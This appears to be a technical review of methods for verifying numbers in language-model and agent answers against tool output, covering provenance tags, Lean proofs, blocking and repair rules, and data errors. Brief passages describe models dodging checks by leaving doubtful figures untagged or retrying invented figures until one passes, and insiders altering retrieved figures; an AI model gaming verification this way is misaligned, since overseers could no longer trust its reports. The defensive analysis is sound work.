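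Vibe-Trading, by Wu and colleagues, is designed to catch this kind of error. The model submits its answer with a list of declarations. Each declaration names the tool call, field or run that a number came from, and the program compares the number only with the value there. For a derived figure, the model declares an expression, and the program checks both the result and the source of each input. The program removes the declarations before the user sees the answer.

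Wu and colleagues tested the check on 24 prepared claims about two backtests, which are simulations of a trading strategy on past data. The claims covered four measures, such as the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with its risk. Eight claims were correct, eight gave the value from the other backtest, and eight gave invented values. The full check judged all 24 correctly. When the researchers pooled the values from both backtests and ignored their sources, the check accepted all eight claims that gave the other backtest's value.

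The comparison shows that the reference to the run accounts for the difference, but not how reliably a model would cite the right run, because the researchers wrote the claims and references themselves. They also chose invented values clearly different from those in either run, so the test contained no chance matches.

A model can give the correct reference for a figure and still describe the figure wrongly. In two other trials, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash priced stock options and reported theta, the change in an option's price as time passes. The tool had returned the change per day, but both reports called it the change per year. The number was correct and had a source, so only a check of the unit could have found the error. Wu and colleagues propose storing the measure and unit with each result in a form that a program can compare with the report.

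### Proving the whole statement

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, applies the check to a complete statement instead of a number. His system, EG-VAR, uses Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It works in five steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal statement with a gap for the answer.
2. The model requests data, and the surrounding program runs the tools and records their results as evidence. The model can't create this evidence itself.
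3. Rules prepared in advance for each table turn the stored cells into facts. For example, a row that contains "South" and 287.9 becomes the fact that South sold $287.9 thousand.
4. The model fills in the answer and writes a proof that it follows from these facts.
5. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "Verified". If no attempt succeeds within a fixed number of steps, the system gives no answer.

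With correct rules for the sales table, the model couldn't prove that East sold 287.9, because the only fact with that value is about South. The proof therefore verifies what the figure describes as well as its value.

Ren proves that every verified answer depends only on recorded tool results and the declared rules, and that every step in its proof is valid in Lean. As with Proof-Carrying Numbers, these guarantees hold by construction, because the only rule that creates verified evidence takes a tool record as its input. Anyone can recheck the proof without running the language model.

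The guarantees don't cover the translation from ordinary language into formal statements. A conference abstract on the same system, *EG-VAR*, divides verified but wrong answers into three groups: those without proper tool evidence, those with faulty reasoning, and those where the model formalised the question wrongly. The kernel and the tool records rule out the first two groups but not the third. A mistake in the rules for a table can also allow a valid proof of a false statement.

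The results depend heavily on who writes the formal statement. Ren used 120 questions about tables from TableBench. EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools but no proofs, answered 114 correctly. However, the formal statements in this test were correct because Ren had prepared them in advance with a separate process.

When Claude wrote the statements itself, only 101 answers (84.2%) were correct. The system left eight questions unanswered, and Ren attributed seven disagreements to ambiguous questions or errors in the reference answers. In the remaining four cases (3.3%), Claude formalised the question wrongly. Claude Opus did so in two cases (1.7%). Claude's four errors are only a small improvement on the six wrong answers it gave with ordinary tools, and the system left more questions unanswered. The main benefit in this test is that an auditor can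 inspect the statement and proof behind each verified answer.

Ren also tested whether the system would follow a table that contradicts common knowledge, such as one in which Mont Blanc is lower than Monte Rosa. With ordinary tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the altered table on 16 of 20 questions with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with smaller ones. Otherwise, it gave the answer that was true before the change. EG-VAR followed the table every time, because a remembered figure can't serve as evidence in a proof. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also followed the table on all 40 questions with ordinary tools, so how much EG-VAR helps depends on the model.

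### What each design guarantees

In all six designs, the model chooses which source to link to each figure. The designs differ in how much of that link a program checks.

| Design | Who supplies the link | Who checks it | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymGen | The model names a field | A parser, which only looks up the field | The inserted value is the one in the field | The choice of field; numbers typed as text |
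| Proof-Carrying Numbers | The model copies a record's identifier | A program in the display | The number matches the named record under the policy | The sentence around the number; untagged and derived figures stay unmarked |
| ScientistOne | The model names a log line or file entry | A program for numbers, with model judgments for other claims | The number is within 5% of one on the cited line | Small copying errors; the description of the number |
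| VERITYGATE | The model declares records, names and numbers | A program | Each declared number appears somewhere in the evidence, and the cited record has the right type | Which record or card the number belongs to; undeclared numbers |
| Vibe-Trading | The model names a call, field or run, or gives an expression | A program | The number matches that source, or the expression's inputs have sources | Units and financial meaning |
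| EG-VAR | The model writes a formal statement and proof, using prepared table rules | Lean's kernel | The statement follows from tool results and the rules | The translation into a formal statement; the rules themselves |

For most systems that answer questions from a database, formal proofs would be more work than the errors justify. A tag with a record identifier takes much less work and also makes the binding check easier. When the model tags East's 287.9 with South's record, the program only has to compare the region in the sentence with the region in that record, without searching for the source or scoring the surrounding words.

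The program should also run an ordinary number extractor over the answer to find untagged figures. Otherwise, a model can avoid every warning by leaving doubtful figures untagged, and training that penalises warnings could encourage this.

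## When to block, repair or release an answer

After checking every number, the system applies a rule to decide whether to block, repair or release the whole answer. In the sales answer, a full check traces 412.6 and 1,255.6. It does not trace the claim that East's figure is 287.9, which is South's figure, or the claim that the profit margin is 28%.

| Rule | Effect on the sales answer |
|---|---|
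| Block if any number is untraced | Blocks it |
| Block if three or more numbers are untraced | Releases it, because only two are |
| Block if more than a quarter of the numbers are untraced | Blocks it, because half are |
| Block if the untraced numbers carry too much weight | Depends on the weights |
| Block if the answer has figures but no tool ran | Releases it, because the database query ran |

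Blocking any text that contains an untraced number works well when a false alarm does little harm. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, applies this rule to its own text, using a program that compares every number with a register of verified claims. If the program flags a correct number, someone only has to add the missing entry. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) uses the rule to score question-answering systems, counting an answer as grounded only if every figure in it appears in the retrieved text. In a live system, a false alarm keeps a correct answer from the user.

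### Counting untraced numbers

Suppose that a check wrongly flags a share *q* of honest numbers, meaning correct numbers that have a source. If the flags are independent of one another, the probability that an honest answer with *n* numbers gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the check wrongly flags 5% of supported numbers (*q* = 5%), it would block 64% of fully supported answers with 20 numbers (*n* = 20). It would block 23% of those with five numbers and 92% of those with 50. To block only 5% of fully supported answers with 20 numbers, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one supported number in 390.

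Requiring *k* flags before blocking reduces these false alarms. The probability of blocking an honest answer is then

1 − Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *q*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* numbers out of *n*. The table compares an honest answer with one that contains 19 honest numbers and one invented number, which the check always flags.

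| Flags needed to block | Honest answers blocked | Answers with one invented number blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 6.7% |

Blocking an answer only when the checker flags three or more numbers stops few answers whose numbers are all supported, but it also releases three quarters of the answers with an invented number. The invented number accounts for only one flag, so such an answer is blocked only if the checker also wrongly flags at least two supported numbers.

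If one answer in ten contains an invented number, the rule of three lowers that share only to 8.3% among released answers. Blocking every flagged answer lowers it to zero but withholds 68% of all answers, and only about one in seven of the withheld answers contains an invented number.

These figures assume a fairly accurate check. The strict checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues fails to certify most traceable numbers, and such numbers make up 57% to 72% of those it rejects. With that checker, the strictest rule would block almost every paper.

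### When false flags cluster

The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but they often share a cause. *Arya Forge* (2026), a study of checks on financial training data, ran a filter on 240 correct records covering 12 kinds of calculation. The filter rejected 20 of them, or 8.3%. Those 20 were the only records on the cash conversion cycle, which measures how long a company's money is tied up in its operations.

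*VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs that language models wrote to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything submitted for a task. Guo and colleagues attribute 31% of FinGround's false alarms to restated figures, where a filing contains both an original value and a later correction. An answer about a restated year could easily trigger several of these false alarms at once.

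Clustering of false flags changes which rule is better. In an extreme case, the check flags every number in 5% of honest answers and none in the other 95%. The average false-flag rate is still 5%. Blocking on any flag still catches every answer with an invented number, but it now withholds 5% of honest answers instead of 64%. The rule of three also withholds 5% of honest answers, but it catches only 5% of answers with an invented number.

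Real errors can cluster too. If a model reads a column in dollars as thousands of dollars, every figure it takes from that column is wrong, so even a rule that acts only on three or more unsupported figures will probably catch the mistake. A per-number error rate is not enough to choose a rule, so the developer has to test the rule on complete answers.

### Shares and weighted scores

A rule that limits the share of untraced numbers adjusts for length, but it allows more errors in longer answers. If the limit is 10%, an answer with 20 numbers can contain two untraced figures and one with 100 numbers can contain ten. Suppose a user asks only for the profit margin, and the model invents a margin of 28% and adds three correct sales figures. The untraced share is 25%, so the rule blocks the answer. If the model adds eight more correct sales figures, the share falls to 8.3% and the answer passes,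 although the profit margin is still false.

The share of claims that pass can also rise when an answer becomes less useful. In Gupta's credit-card test, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations with and without a structured set of evidence. Before any repair, 26.1% of its claims passed without the evidence and 19.7% passed with it. Without the evidence, the model mentioned fewer names and numbers, so it had fewer chances to make errors. But those explanations also contained fewer verified claims, an average of 1.29 compared with 1.60.

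A weighted score gives important numbers more influence. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of number *i*, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the number is untraced and 0 otherwise, the score is

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

The weighted score is still an average, so a long answer can hide an error. If the margin has a weight of 5 and 19 other numbers each have a weight of 1, a false margin alone gives a score of 21%. With 100 other numbers, the score falls to 4.8%.

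It is safer to block the answer if any figure the user requested is untraced, and only mark other untraced figures. Suppose the user requested two of the 20 numbers, and the check wrongly flags 5% of supported numbers independently. This rule then blocks 9.8% of answers whose numbers are all supported. It also blocks every answer in which the check flags a false requested figure. If the check flags an invented number elsewhere, the answer is still released with a warning.

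### ProvenanceGuard

Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, tested a complete system for blocking and repairing answers. Their data are 281 recorded runs of a medical agent that uses patient records and literature searches. The system checks every factual claim, whether or not it contains a number, in six steps:

1. A program splits the answer into single facts. It is supposed to keep numbers, units and dates exactly as written.
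2. An embedding model finds the tool output most similar to each claim.
3. A second model judges whether that output supports the claim. If the claim contains a number that is missing from the relevant passage, it counts as unsupported.
4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these signals into a probability of support. The claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65.
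5. The program compares the source it found with the source that the answer names. A fact from the patient's chart fails if the answer attributes it to the literature.
6. The system blocks the answer if any claim fails.

Alvarez and colleagues chose the 0.65 cut-off by trying values from 0.01 to 0.99 on 367 claims and keeping the one with the best F1 score for blocking. They then tested it on 361 claims from 40 other runs. Language models labelled the claims, and human experts reviewed the labels of the 361 test claims. Alvarez and colleagues also chose to block an answer if any claim fails, but did not compare this rule with one based on the number or share of failing claims.

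The system flagged 138 of the 139 test claims that it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. This gives a recall of 99.3%, a precision of 67.3% and an F1 score of 80.2%. The false-flag rate was 30%, six times the 5% assumed above. With only 40 runs, the 95% interval for the F1 score extends from 66% to 90%. MiniCheck, an existing method that doesn't identify sources, had an F1 score of 78.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

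The runs averaged about nine claims each. If false flags were independent, a fully supported answer with nine claims would pass only 4% of the time, but the system released 108 of the 281 answers, or 38%. Clustered flags and short answers could both explain the gap. The comparison is rough because the system split complete answers into claims using a different method from the one used for the test claims.

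The published rates imply that a variant without the tuned cut-off wrongly flagged 48 supported claims instead of 67, but missed ten unsupported claims instead of one. Alvarez and colleagues kept the cut-off because they consider a needless block less harmful than an unsupported medical claim.

The way a program splits an answer into claims also affects the decision. On a harder set of 59 questions with many similar sources, the splitter produced 382 claims, compared with 263 in a reference version, and each extra claim is another chance for the answer to be blocked. The system blocked all 59 answers, so its decision didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The splitter also has a serious weakness for checking numbers, because it preserved the exact values in only 56.3% of the matched claims that contained any.

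### Grid-Mind and figures without a tool call

A simpler rule checks only whether the model ran a tool, without tracing individual numbers. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses this rule in an agent that assesses whether a power grid can accept a new generator or a large new consumer. When asked for the maximum load at one point of a standard test grid, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 megawatts without running the simulation. That was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 megawatts.

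Grid-Mind has three layers of defence against such answers:

- **Instructions:** The prompt forbids the model from giving specific values for parts of the grid unless they come from a simulation or a published standard.
- **Forced tool use:** A fixed program recognises questions about capacity and runs the capacity search itself, before the model can answer. If the question lacks necessary details, the program asks for them.
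- **Warning:** Regular expressions search the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If no suitable tool ran in that turn, and the text around the number contains no exempt phrase such as a reference to a standard, the program adds a warning that tells the user to request a simulation.

Forced tool use would have prevented the 127-megawatt answer if the program had recognised the question. The warning layer is much weaker because one suitable tool call exempts every number in the answer. If the agent simulates one point of the grid and invents a limit for another, the user gets no warning. The same rule would release the sales answer with its invented margin.

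Shamseldein tested the agent with and without two layers, forced tool use and the warning, using eight capacity questions for each of two DeepSeek models and two other questions for one of them. With or without the layers, the models ran the capacity search for every capacity question and the program found no invented figures. The test therefore doesn't show that the layers reduce fabrication. It is also small. A model that invents a figure in 30% of its answers has a 6% chance of answering eight questions without inventing one. The layers cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 to 28 seconds.

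The zero also depends on what the regular expressions can find. Shamseldein acknowledges that fixed patterns may miss numbers in conversational or paraphrased sentences, and proposes tracing each number to its tool call instead. He also says human review is the intended default when the system can't ground a number, but the warning layer only adds text to the answer.

### Which cut-offs have evidence behind them

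Few papers test their published cut-offs on new data. *EverydayGPT* (2026), which describes a question-answering system, sets its confidence cut-off at about 0.5 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. The system's F1 score varied only between 0.213 and 0.226, so F1 gives little reason to prefer 0.5. The refusal rate is more informative because it rose sharply at cut-offs above 0.7.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system, HALO, that scores each value extracted from a document. A value scores higher if it appears in the source, is near the expected label and falls within a plausible range. HALO sends documents with low scores to a human reviewer. The paper's example, set at an insurer, also has targets for the whole workload of at most 0.20 for hallucination rate and at least 0.90 for correctness. The corrected system misses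 the second target, reaching 0.88. The insurer is fictional and the figures are illustrative, so they aren't evidence for any cut-off.

Cloud providers leave the choice to their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a filter that scores an answer against reference text and rejects or flags it if the score is below a threshold. Its documentation recommends higher thresholds for safety-critical applications and lower ones for creative tasks.

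| Source | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | A claim fails if its probability of support is below 0.65 | Selected on 367 claims and tested on 361 others |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Any failing claim blocks the answer | Design choice |
| Shamseldein | A figure without a suitable tool call triggers a warning | Design choice; the test contained no detected failures |
| Tesseract Academy | A figure missing from the cited page flags the answer | Design choice, then measured on 1,617 answers |
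| *EverydayGPT* | Confidence of about 0.5 | Several values tried; F1 score almost flat |
| Răduță and colleagues | Hallucination rate of 0.20, correctness of 0.90 | Illustrative example |
| AWS | Threshold set by the customer | Left to the customer |

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work, defines the two error rates to report for a check. The false-accept rate α is the share of defective answers that pass, and the false-reject rate β is the share of correct answers that fail. A check that rejects everything has an α of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much alone.

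*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested the checks in an agent that queries business databases. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in development were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in a separate validation set. These shares differ from α, which is the share of wrong answers that pass.

That system runs two checks in sequence, and both use the same definitions of business terms, so a wrong definition can get past both. Răduță and colleagues, by contrast, calculate the share of errors that escape HALO by multiplying the shares that each layer misses. If two layers each miss 5% of errors, this gives 0.25%, but if they miss the same errors, 5% still escape.

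An operator can detect false acceptance without an answer key by asking questions that have no valid answer. *VerifiQuant* (2026) builds finance questions that lack a necessary input or leave a convention unspecified, so no single number is a valid answer without qualification. Any number that passes the system's checks is then an error. To estimate false rejections, an operator can run a new check on live traffic without enforcing it. Databricks, a data platform, has a dry-run mode that does this and logs each verdict.

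The final choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the FinanceBench study by Tesseract Academy, the published rates imply that checking figures against the cited page flagged about 290 wrong answers and 348 correct ones. Withholding all of them is worthwhile if releasing a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. Answers that showed incorrect arithmetic were nearly always wrong, so Tesseract Academy recommends blocking them outright.

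### What to do with a failing answer

The system can do several things with an answer that fails. For the sales answer, the results would be:

| Action | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Mark the untraced numbers | The whole answer, with warnings next to 287.9 and 28% |
| Delete every sentence with an untraced number | Nothing, because both sentences contain one |
| Rewrite from the tool output | East's correct figure of 351.4, and a note that the database has no costs from which to calculate a margin |
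| Refuse | A message that the system could not verify the answer |
| Send to a human reviewer | A corrected answer, but later |

Marking keeps all the correct information and is the option least harmed by false flags. Agentic FinSearch puts a badge next to each number it has processed and links it to the filing. The reader still has to notice the mark and act on it, so marking doesn't work if the answer goes straight into another program. False warnings also make real ones less noticeable. If 5% of correct numbers are wrongly flagged, an answer with 19 correct numbers and one invented number has on average about one false warning in addition to the real one.

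Deleting sentences is easy to automate but removes correct figures along with wrong ones. It can also leave an answer that is true but misleading, such as when "sales rose in three regions but fell by 30% in the fourth" loses its second half. Removing only the number avoids some of this damage. Even so, in the four trials of the trading framework by Wu and colleagues, every saved result was correct, yet the system released only one answer in full. It removed figures from two and declined to confirm the fourth.

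Rewriting works best when the evidence contains the right value and the program can identify it. For example, the program can look up the label "East", find 351.4 and insert it without calling the model again. No lookup can supply the profit margin, so a rewrite should leave it out and explain why.

Refusing to answer keeps unsupported figures from reaching the user but can leave them with nothing, so the message should explain what went wrong. *VerifiQuant* contrasts methods that abstain because a probability is too low with methods that name the cause, such as a missing input. A user who is told that the database has no cost data knows what to supply.

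In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), the agent's control program limits how many times each stage can be rejected. An agent that reaches the limit stops and names the stage that failed. In a pilot, the version with checks and no planning step answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two. The versions without checks answered none, because every run hit a step or token limit. The pilot covered only five different questions and one small model, so it is better evidence of how agents stop than of how accurate they are.

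Human review can correct both kinds of mistake the check makes, if reviewers see the right answers and have time to review them. In the 5% example, if one answer in ten contains an invented number, blocking every flagged answer would send reviewers 677 of every 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain an invented number. Guo and colleagues require people to verify every numerical claim where small errors have serious consequences, because FinGround missed more than a quarter of wrong values that were close to the truth. In that case, the check can help reviewers find the source of each number, but they still have to read every numerical claim.

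### Rewriting until the check passes

Many systems send a failing answer back to the model for revision and then check the new version. This works if the model uses the feedback to find the right figure. If the model just invents another figure, each retry is another chance for a wrong number to match the retrieved data by coincidence and pass the check.

With the sales data, 21 of the 99 whole percentages match some calculation. If the model picks a new margin at random each time, the probability that at least one of *r* attempts passes is

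1 − (1 − 21/99)<sup>*r*</sup>

Out of 100 answers with an invented margin, about 21 pass the check at the first attempt, 17 at the second and 13 at the third. With three attempts allowed, the system therefore releases about 51 answers with invented margins.

The formula assumes independent attempts. Retrying doesn't help a model that repeats the same margin, but one that uses the error messages to work out which figures pass can do better than chance. If the margin must be given to one decimal place, the probability of passing within three attempts falls to 6.2%.

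*TableVision* (2026) analyses a similar effect in the transcription of historical tables, where a column passes if its numbers are consistent with its total. Without repair, a column with a single misread number fails, so errors pass only if two or more cancel out. But long columns that the system repairs until they pass have nearly twice the error rate of unchecked readings. This can happen when the system changes a correct cell to make the total fit, leaving two wrong numbers in the column instead of one.

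Passing the check after repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. Alvarez and colleagues report that all 173 blocked answers passed after their repair loop revised them, but the same system both blocked the answers and approved the revisions. In 144 of the 173 cases, the answer passed only after the loop replaced the remaining unverified content with a cautious response that makes no factual claim. Alvarez and colleagues state that the result shows consistency within the system and doesn't independently prove that the revised answers are complete. Gupta's models likewise dropped some claims during repair instead of correcting them.

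A repair loop is safer if the model must provide new evidence with each attempt. The model can run another query, correct a reference to a source or state a different calculation, but it shouldn't just replace one unsupported number with another. The program can enforce this by comparing the two versions and rejecting any changed number whose source and calculation are both the same as before. It should also check that any new calculation fits the wording of the claim.

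The system should limit the number of attempts and record how many each answer needed. With three independent attempts, the probability of a chance match must be below about 1.7% per attempt to keep the total below 5%. A second check whose results are not fed back to the model gives better evidence than rerunning the first, especially if it uses different information.

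## When the tool data themselves are wrong

Every check described so far treats the tool output as correct. If the output is wrong and the model copies it, the answer passes, no matter how strict the tolerance or the binding rules are. A program that inserts the values itself would also insert the wrong value.

### Queries with the wrong filter or period

Suppose a user asks for third-quarter sales and the model writes a query for the second quarter. The database correctly returns second-quarter figures, and the model reports them as third-quarter sales. A binding check can detect the mismatch if the program labels the returned values with the dates in the query, but every figure will pass if the program labels them with the quarter the user requested.

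*EntSQL* (2026) tests how well language models turn business questions into SQL database queries when the rules they need are in long company documents. In 54.6% of the failed cases, the main error was a wrong filter. Another 14.4% had the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, and 10.0% combined the data wrongly. A query with any of these errors can still run and return a number.

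Letting the model correct its own query mostly fixes errors that stop the query from running, rather than errors that make it return the wrong data. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction repaired all but one of the non-timeout errors that stopped a query from running. It did not repair queries that ran but confused two columns with similar names.

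A program can instead compare the query with the question. The agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* checks that a query applied the requested period and every filter that the company's definition requires. It also rejects empty results. If the model misspells a region's name in a filter, the query matches no rows and a count returns 0. The answer "no late orders" then traces to a real tool output, even if the region has late orders.

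On the benchmark's test questions, all 24 of the agent's answers to answerable questions were correct, but it also answered 13 questions when it should have asked what the user meant or declined to answer. One person designed the synthetic data, the questions and the agent, and had to remove five phrases from the agent's vocabulary because they came from the test questions, so the result is only weak evidence of how such checks would perform in a real company.

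### When a field means something else

Suppose a project database contains 60 items whose due date has passed. The team has finished 41 of them and cancelled four, so 15 still need work. A tool counts every item past its due date and returns 60 in a field named `overdue_count`. The user asks how many items are overdue, and the model answers 60.

The number and its label both match the tool data exactly, and a model required to cite its source would cite the right field. A binding check could catch a model that cited the count for a single team, but here the field's definition is wrong. Recomputation returns 60 again if the program also counts by due date alone. To get 15, the program needs each item's status and a rule that excludes finished and cancelled items.

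The usual remedy is to define "overdue" once, in code that both the tool and the checker use, so that their definitions can't diverge. But the checker then can't catch a mistake in that code, so someone who knows the business has to approve the definition.

Written definitions also help the model choose the right data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database. Given only the table and column names, the models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly. A short document of definitions raised this to between 67.7% and 68.7%, though nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. The document specified, for example, whether "sales" includes shops as well as online orders, and whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the latest date in the data. Both researchers work for Cube, which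 sells software for managing such definitions.

Definitions also change. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys something in January and gets a refund in February. The refund reduces February's sales under one definition and January's under another. Until someone receives such a refund, both definitions give the same January total, so a query that uses the outdated definition still returns the right number.

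They therefore distinguish a query that is right on today's data from one that implements the definition. If *q* is the query and *M* the defined measure, the query conforms only if

result of *q* on *D* = *M*(*D*) for every permitted dataset *D*

Comparing the two queries on the current database tests them on only one *D*. In the overdue case, the wrong query gives the right count on any day when every item past its due date is still open. A test database with one finished item past its due date reveals the error, because the wrong query returns 1 and the right one returns 0.

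Zhu, Chen and colleagues built such test data for changes in refunds, tax, exchange-rate dates and the transactions that count. They found 144 combinations of query and definition that did not conform. In 63 of these, or 44%, the query still gave the right result on the current data. Testing each combination on eight artificial datasets exposed 137 of the 144 and rejected none of the 36 combinations with no known discrepancy. A failed test proves that the query is wrong, but a wrong query can still pass all eight. The method also assumes that the approved definition is correct.

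### Out-of-date data

A number that was correct when the tool returned it can be out of date by the time someone reads it. A number can also be incomplete when the tool returns it, because some events reach the database late. If a shop enters a January refund in March, a February report of January's total will omit the refund and an April report will include it. The two totals will differ, although both came from the database.

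The program can store the time of each query and show it next to the figure, but that time doesn't show how old the data are. If the nightly copy from the sales system has failed for a week, today's query still returns last week's figures. The program also needs the time of the last successful update, and it relies on the source to report that time correctly.

### A coating 319.4 metres thick

Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited a notebook that researchers and AI agents use in a materials laboratory. One entry gave a coating thickness of 319.4 metres. The researcher probably meant nanometres, since other coatings in the paper are about that thick. An answer that repeated "319.4 metres" would pass every test of value, unit and binding.

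The notebook stores an uncertainty with many of its values, which it calls a tolerance. After the audit, Penkov and Shen added a rule that flags an entry unless its uncertainty *t* and value *v* satisfy

|*v*|/1000 ≤ *t* ≤ |*v*|

The coating had an uncertainty of 15.3, which is between 0.3194 and 319.4, so the entry passes. The rule compares the uncertainty with the value in the same unit, and choosing the wrong unit changes both by the same factor, so the uncertainty remains 4.8% of the value. The rule does catch entries where only one number has the wrong scale, such as an uncertainty of 10 for a value of 1.49 × 10<sup>−7</sup> metres.

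A plausible range can catch the coating error because it compares the value with a fixed limit. If the laboratory sets a maximum coating thickness of one millimetre, 319.4 metres exceeds it by a factor of more than 300,000. But someone has to set the limit, and setting one is optional in this notebook. A range also misses any error that stays inside it, such as 391.4 nanometres typed for 319.4. Narrower ranges catch more typing errors but also flag more unusual but genuine results. A researcher can confirm a flagged entry, and an agent can save one by setting an override, so the limit protects less if agents may override it freely.

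Comparing an entry with the instrument's file can catch errors that a range check would miss. In six studies, researchers had typed 26 values into the notebook. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software read from an attached file, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One of the four that differed was a hardness entered as 14.1 gigapascals, which the file gave as 8.97. The notebook had no record of whether the file, the software or the choice of measurement points had changed.

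The revised notebook stores the source file, the software version and any manual selection with each value, and can repeat the extraction later. In two trial studies recorded by agents, repeating the extraction gave the same 46 values. This shows that the values are reproducible, but it doesn't show that the manual selections were good ones. The height of one coating, for example, depended on which two areas of the surface the user selected for comparison. The saved selections gave 316 and 358 nanometres, but others gave anything from 230 to 770.

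Penkov and Shen say that their comparison tests whether a record agrees with its file, not whether the measurement is accurate. The trials were short and were run in one laboratory, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook.

### Altered figures in government documents

*RAGShield* addresses deliberate changes by an insider, or someone with an insider's credentials, to figures in the documents that a government system retrieves to answer questions about taxes and benefits. If the attacker changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500, the model copies the new amount and a provenance check traces it to the document.

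A digital signature won't expose the change if the insider can sign the altered document. Comparing embeddings of the old and new passages doesn't help much either, because embeddings mainly represent a passage's topic. Even a change of $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998, where 1 means identical. The paper also offers a proof that embeddings can't detect such changes, but the proof assumes that a new number leaves the model's representation of the surrounding words unchanged. In most current embedding models, a new number does change that representation, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

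The defence compares figures directly:

1. A program extracts each amount with its unit and what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single filer.
2. It looks up the same item in a registry of known values, which it has built from the document collection itself. It ignores the entry from the document under examination.
3. If at least two other sources give the item, the program calculates the share that agree with the amount. Above 80%, it marks the amount as verified. At zero, it marks it as suspicious, and in between as disputed. If there is only one other source, disagreement makes the amount suspicious, but agreement leaves it unverified.
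4. It compares changes with a calendar. US tax amounts normally change on 1 January, so a change in June triggers a warning.
5. If an amount is suspicious or disputed, the system gives the model a passage with the majority value instead.

The main test used five publications from the US tax authority. The program detected all 430 alterations, some as small as $1, while a comparison of embeddings detected 79. However, the alterations were five versions each of 86 values, all of which appear in at least two places. The registry has 199 distinct items, so the test did not measure detection for the other 113. Two sections of the same publication can also count as separate sources, but their agreement gives little protection if one person can edit the whole publication.

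The paper doesn't measure false alarms on unaltered tax documents. It reports no false alarms on 100 general passages, but these contained no government figures to check. The extraction patterns also miss some unusual number formats. In a test that assumed an attacker who knew the design, 43 of 139 altered figures escaped extraction. The method also needs most of the sources to be right, because if most of them contain the same wrong figure, the program may flag the correct one.

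### What each safeguard adds

A second source can reveal errors that can't be detected from the first alone. If a clerk mistypes North's sales, the recorded figure may not match the payments that reached the bank. A dashboard that reads the same sales database would repeat the error. Sales and payments can also differ for good reasons, such as customers paying in a later quarter, so a person has to review the differences or set a rule for which ones matter.

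A check may be only partly independent of the data it tests. To test their notebook, Penkov and Shen wrote a separate program that recalculated the stored values from the raw files. It could detect mistakes in the notebook's software, but a badly calibrated instrument would have given both programs the same wrong data.

A digital signature lets the checker detect changes made to a record after the publisher signed it, as long as the signing key is safe. The figure can still be wrong if the signer didn't check it. A file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, also reveals changes but gives less protection, because someone who can edit both the file and the stored hash can make them match again.

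The table applies each safeguard to the errors in this section.

| Error | Checking query arguments | Range limit | Second source | Signed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter sales reported as third-quarter sales | Detects it | Misses it if both amounts are plausible | Detects it if the source covers the third quarter | Misses it |
| 60 items reported as overdue instead of 15 | Detects it only if the program knows that status matters | Misses it | Detects it if the source excludes finished and cancelled items | Misses it |
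| Week-old copy of the sales data | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the source is more recent | Detects it only if the signed record includes a date and the program checks it |
| Coating thickness of 319.4 metres | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the instrument's file gives the thickness | Misses it if the laboratory signed the wrong entry |
| Deduction changed from $15,000 to $15,500 | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if most sources are unaltered | Detects it only if the person who changed it can't sign |

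### What "every number traced" can mean

A reader who sees the word "verified" can't tell which of these safeguards a system has. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, a paper about test data for programs that detect network attacks, Youssef (2026) describes how such a label misled even the people using it. A set of checks links the paper's measured values to archived records of the computer runs that produced them, and the software that generates the paper stops if a measured value lacks one.

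One of these checks read only a file that it had generated from the records, so it could hardly have found an untraced number. It reported that every number in the manuscript traced to a record. This resembles counting the model's own text as evidence. Another check reported no undefined references, although some citations in the document did not resolve. Both reports were true of what the checks had inspected, but the checks' names implied that they covered much more.

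Youssef therefore lists what the checks cover and leave out. They don't cover prose, fixed settings or figures quoted from other papers, and they don't test whether the code, data labels, data preparation or interpretation is correct. They establish only that a traced number "came from a recorded execution on recorded inputs".

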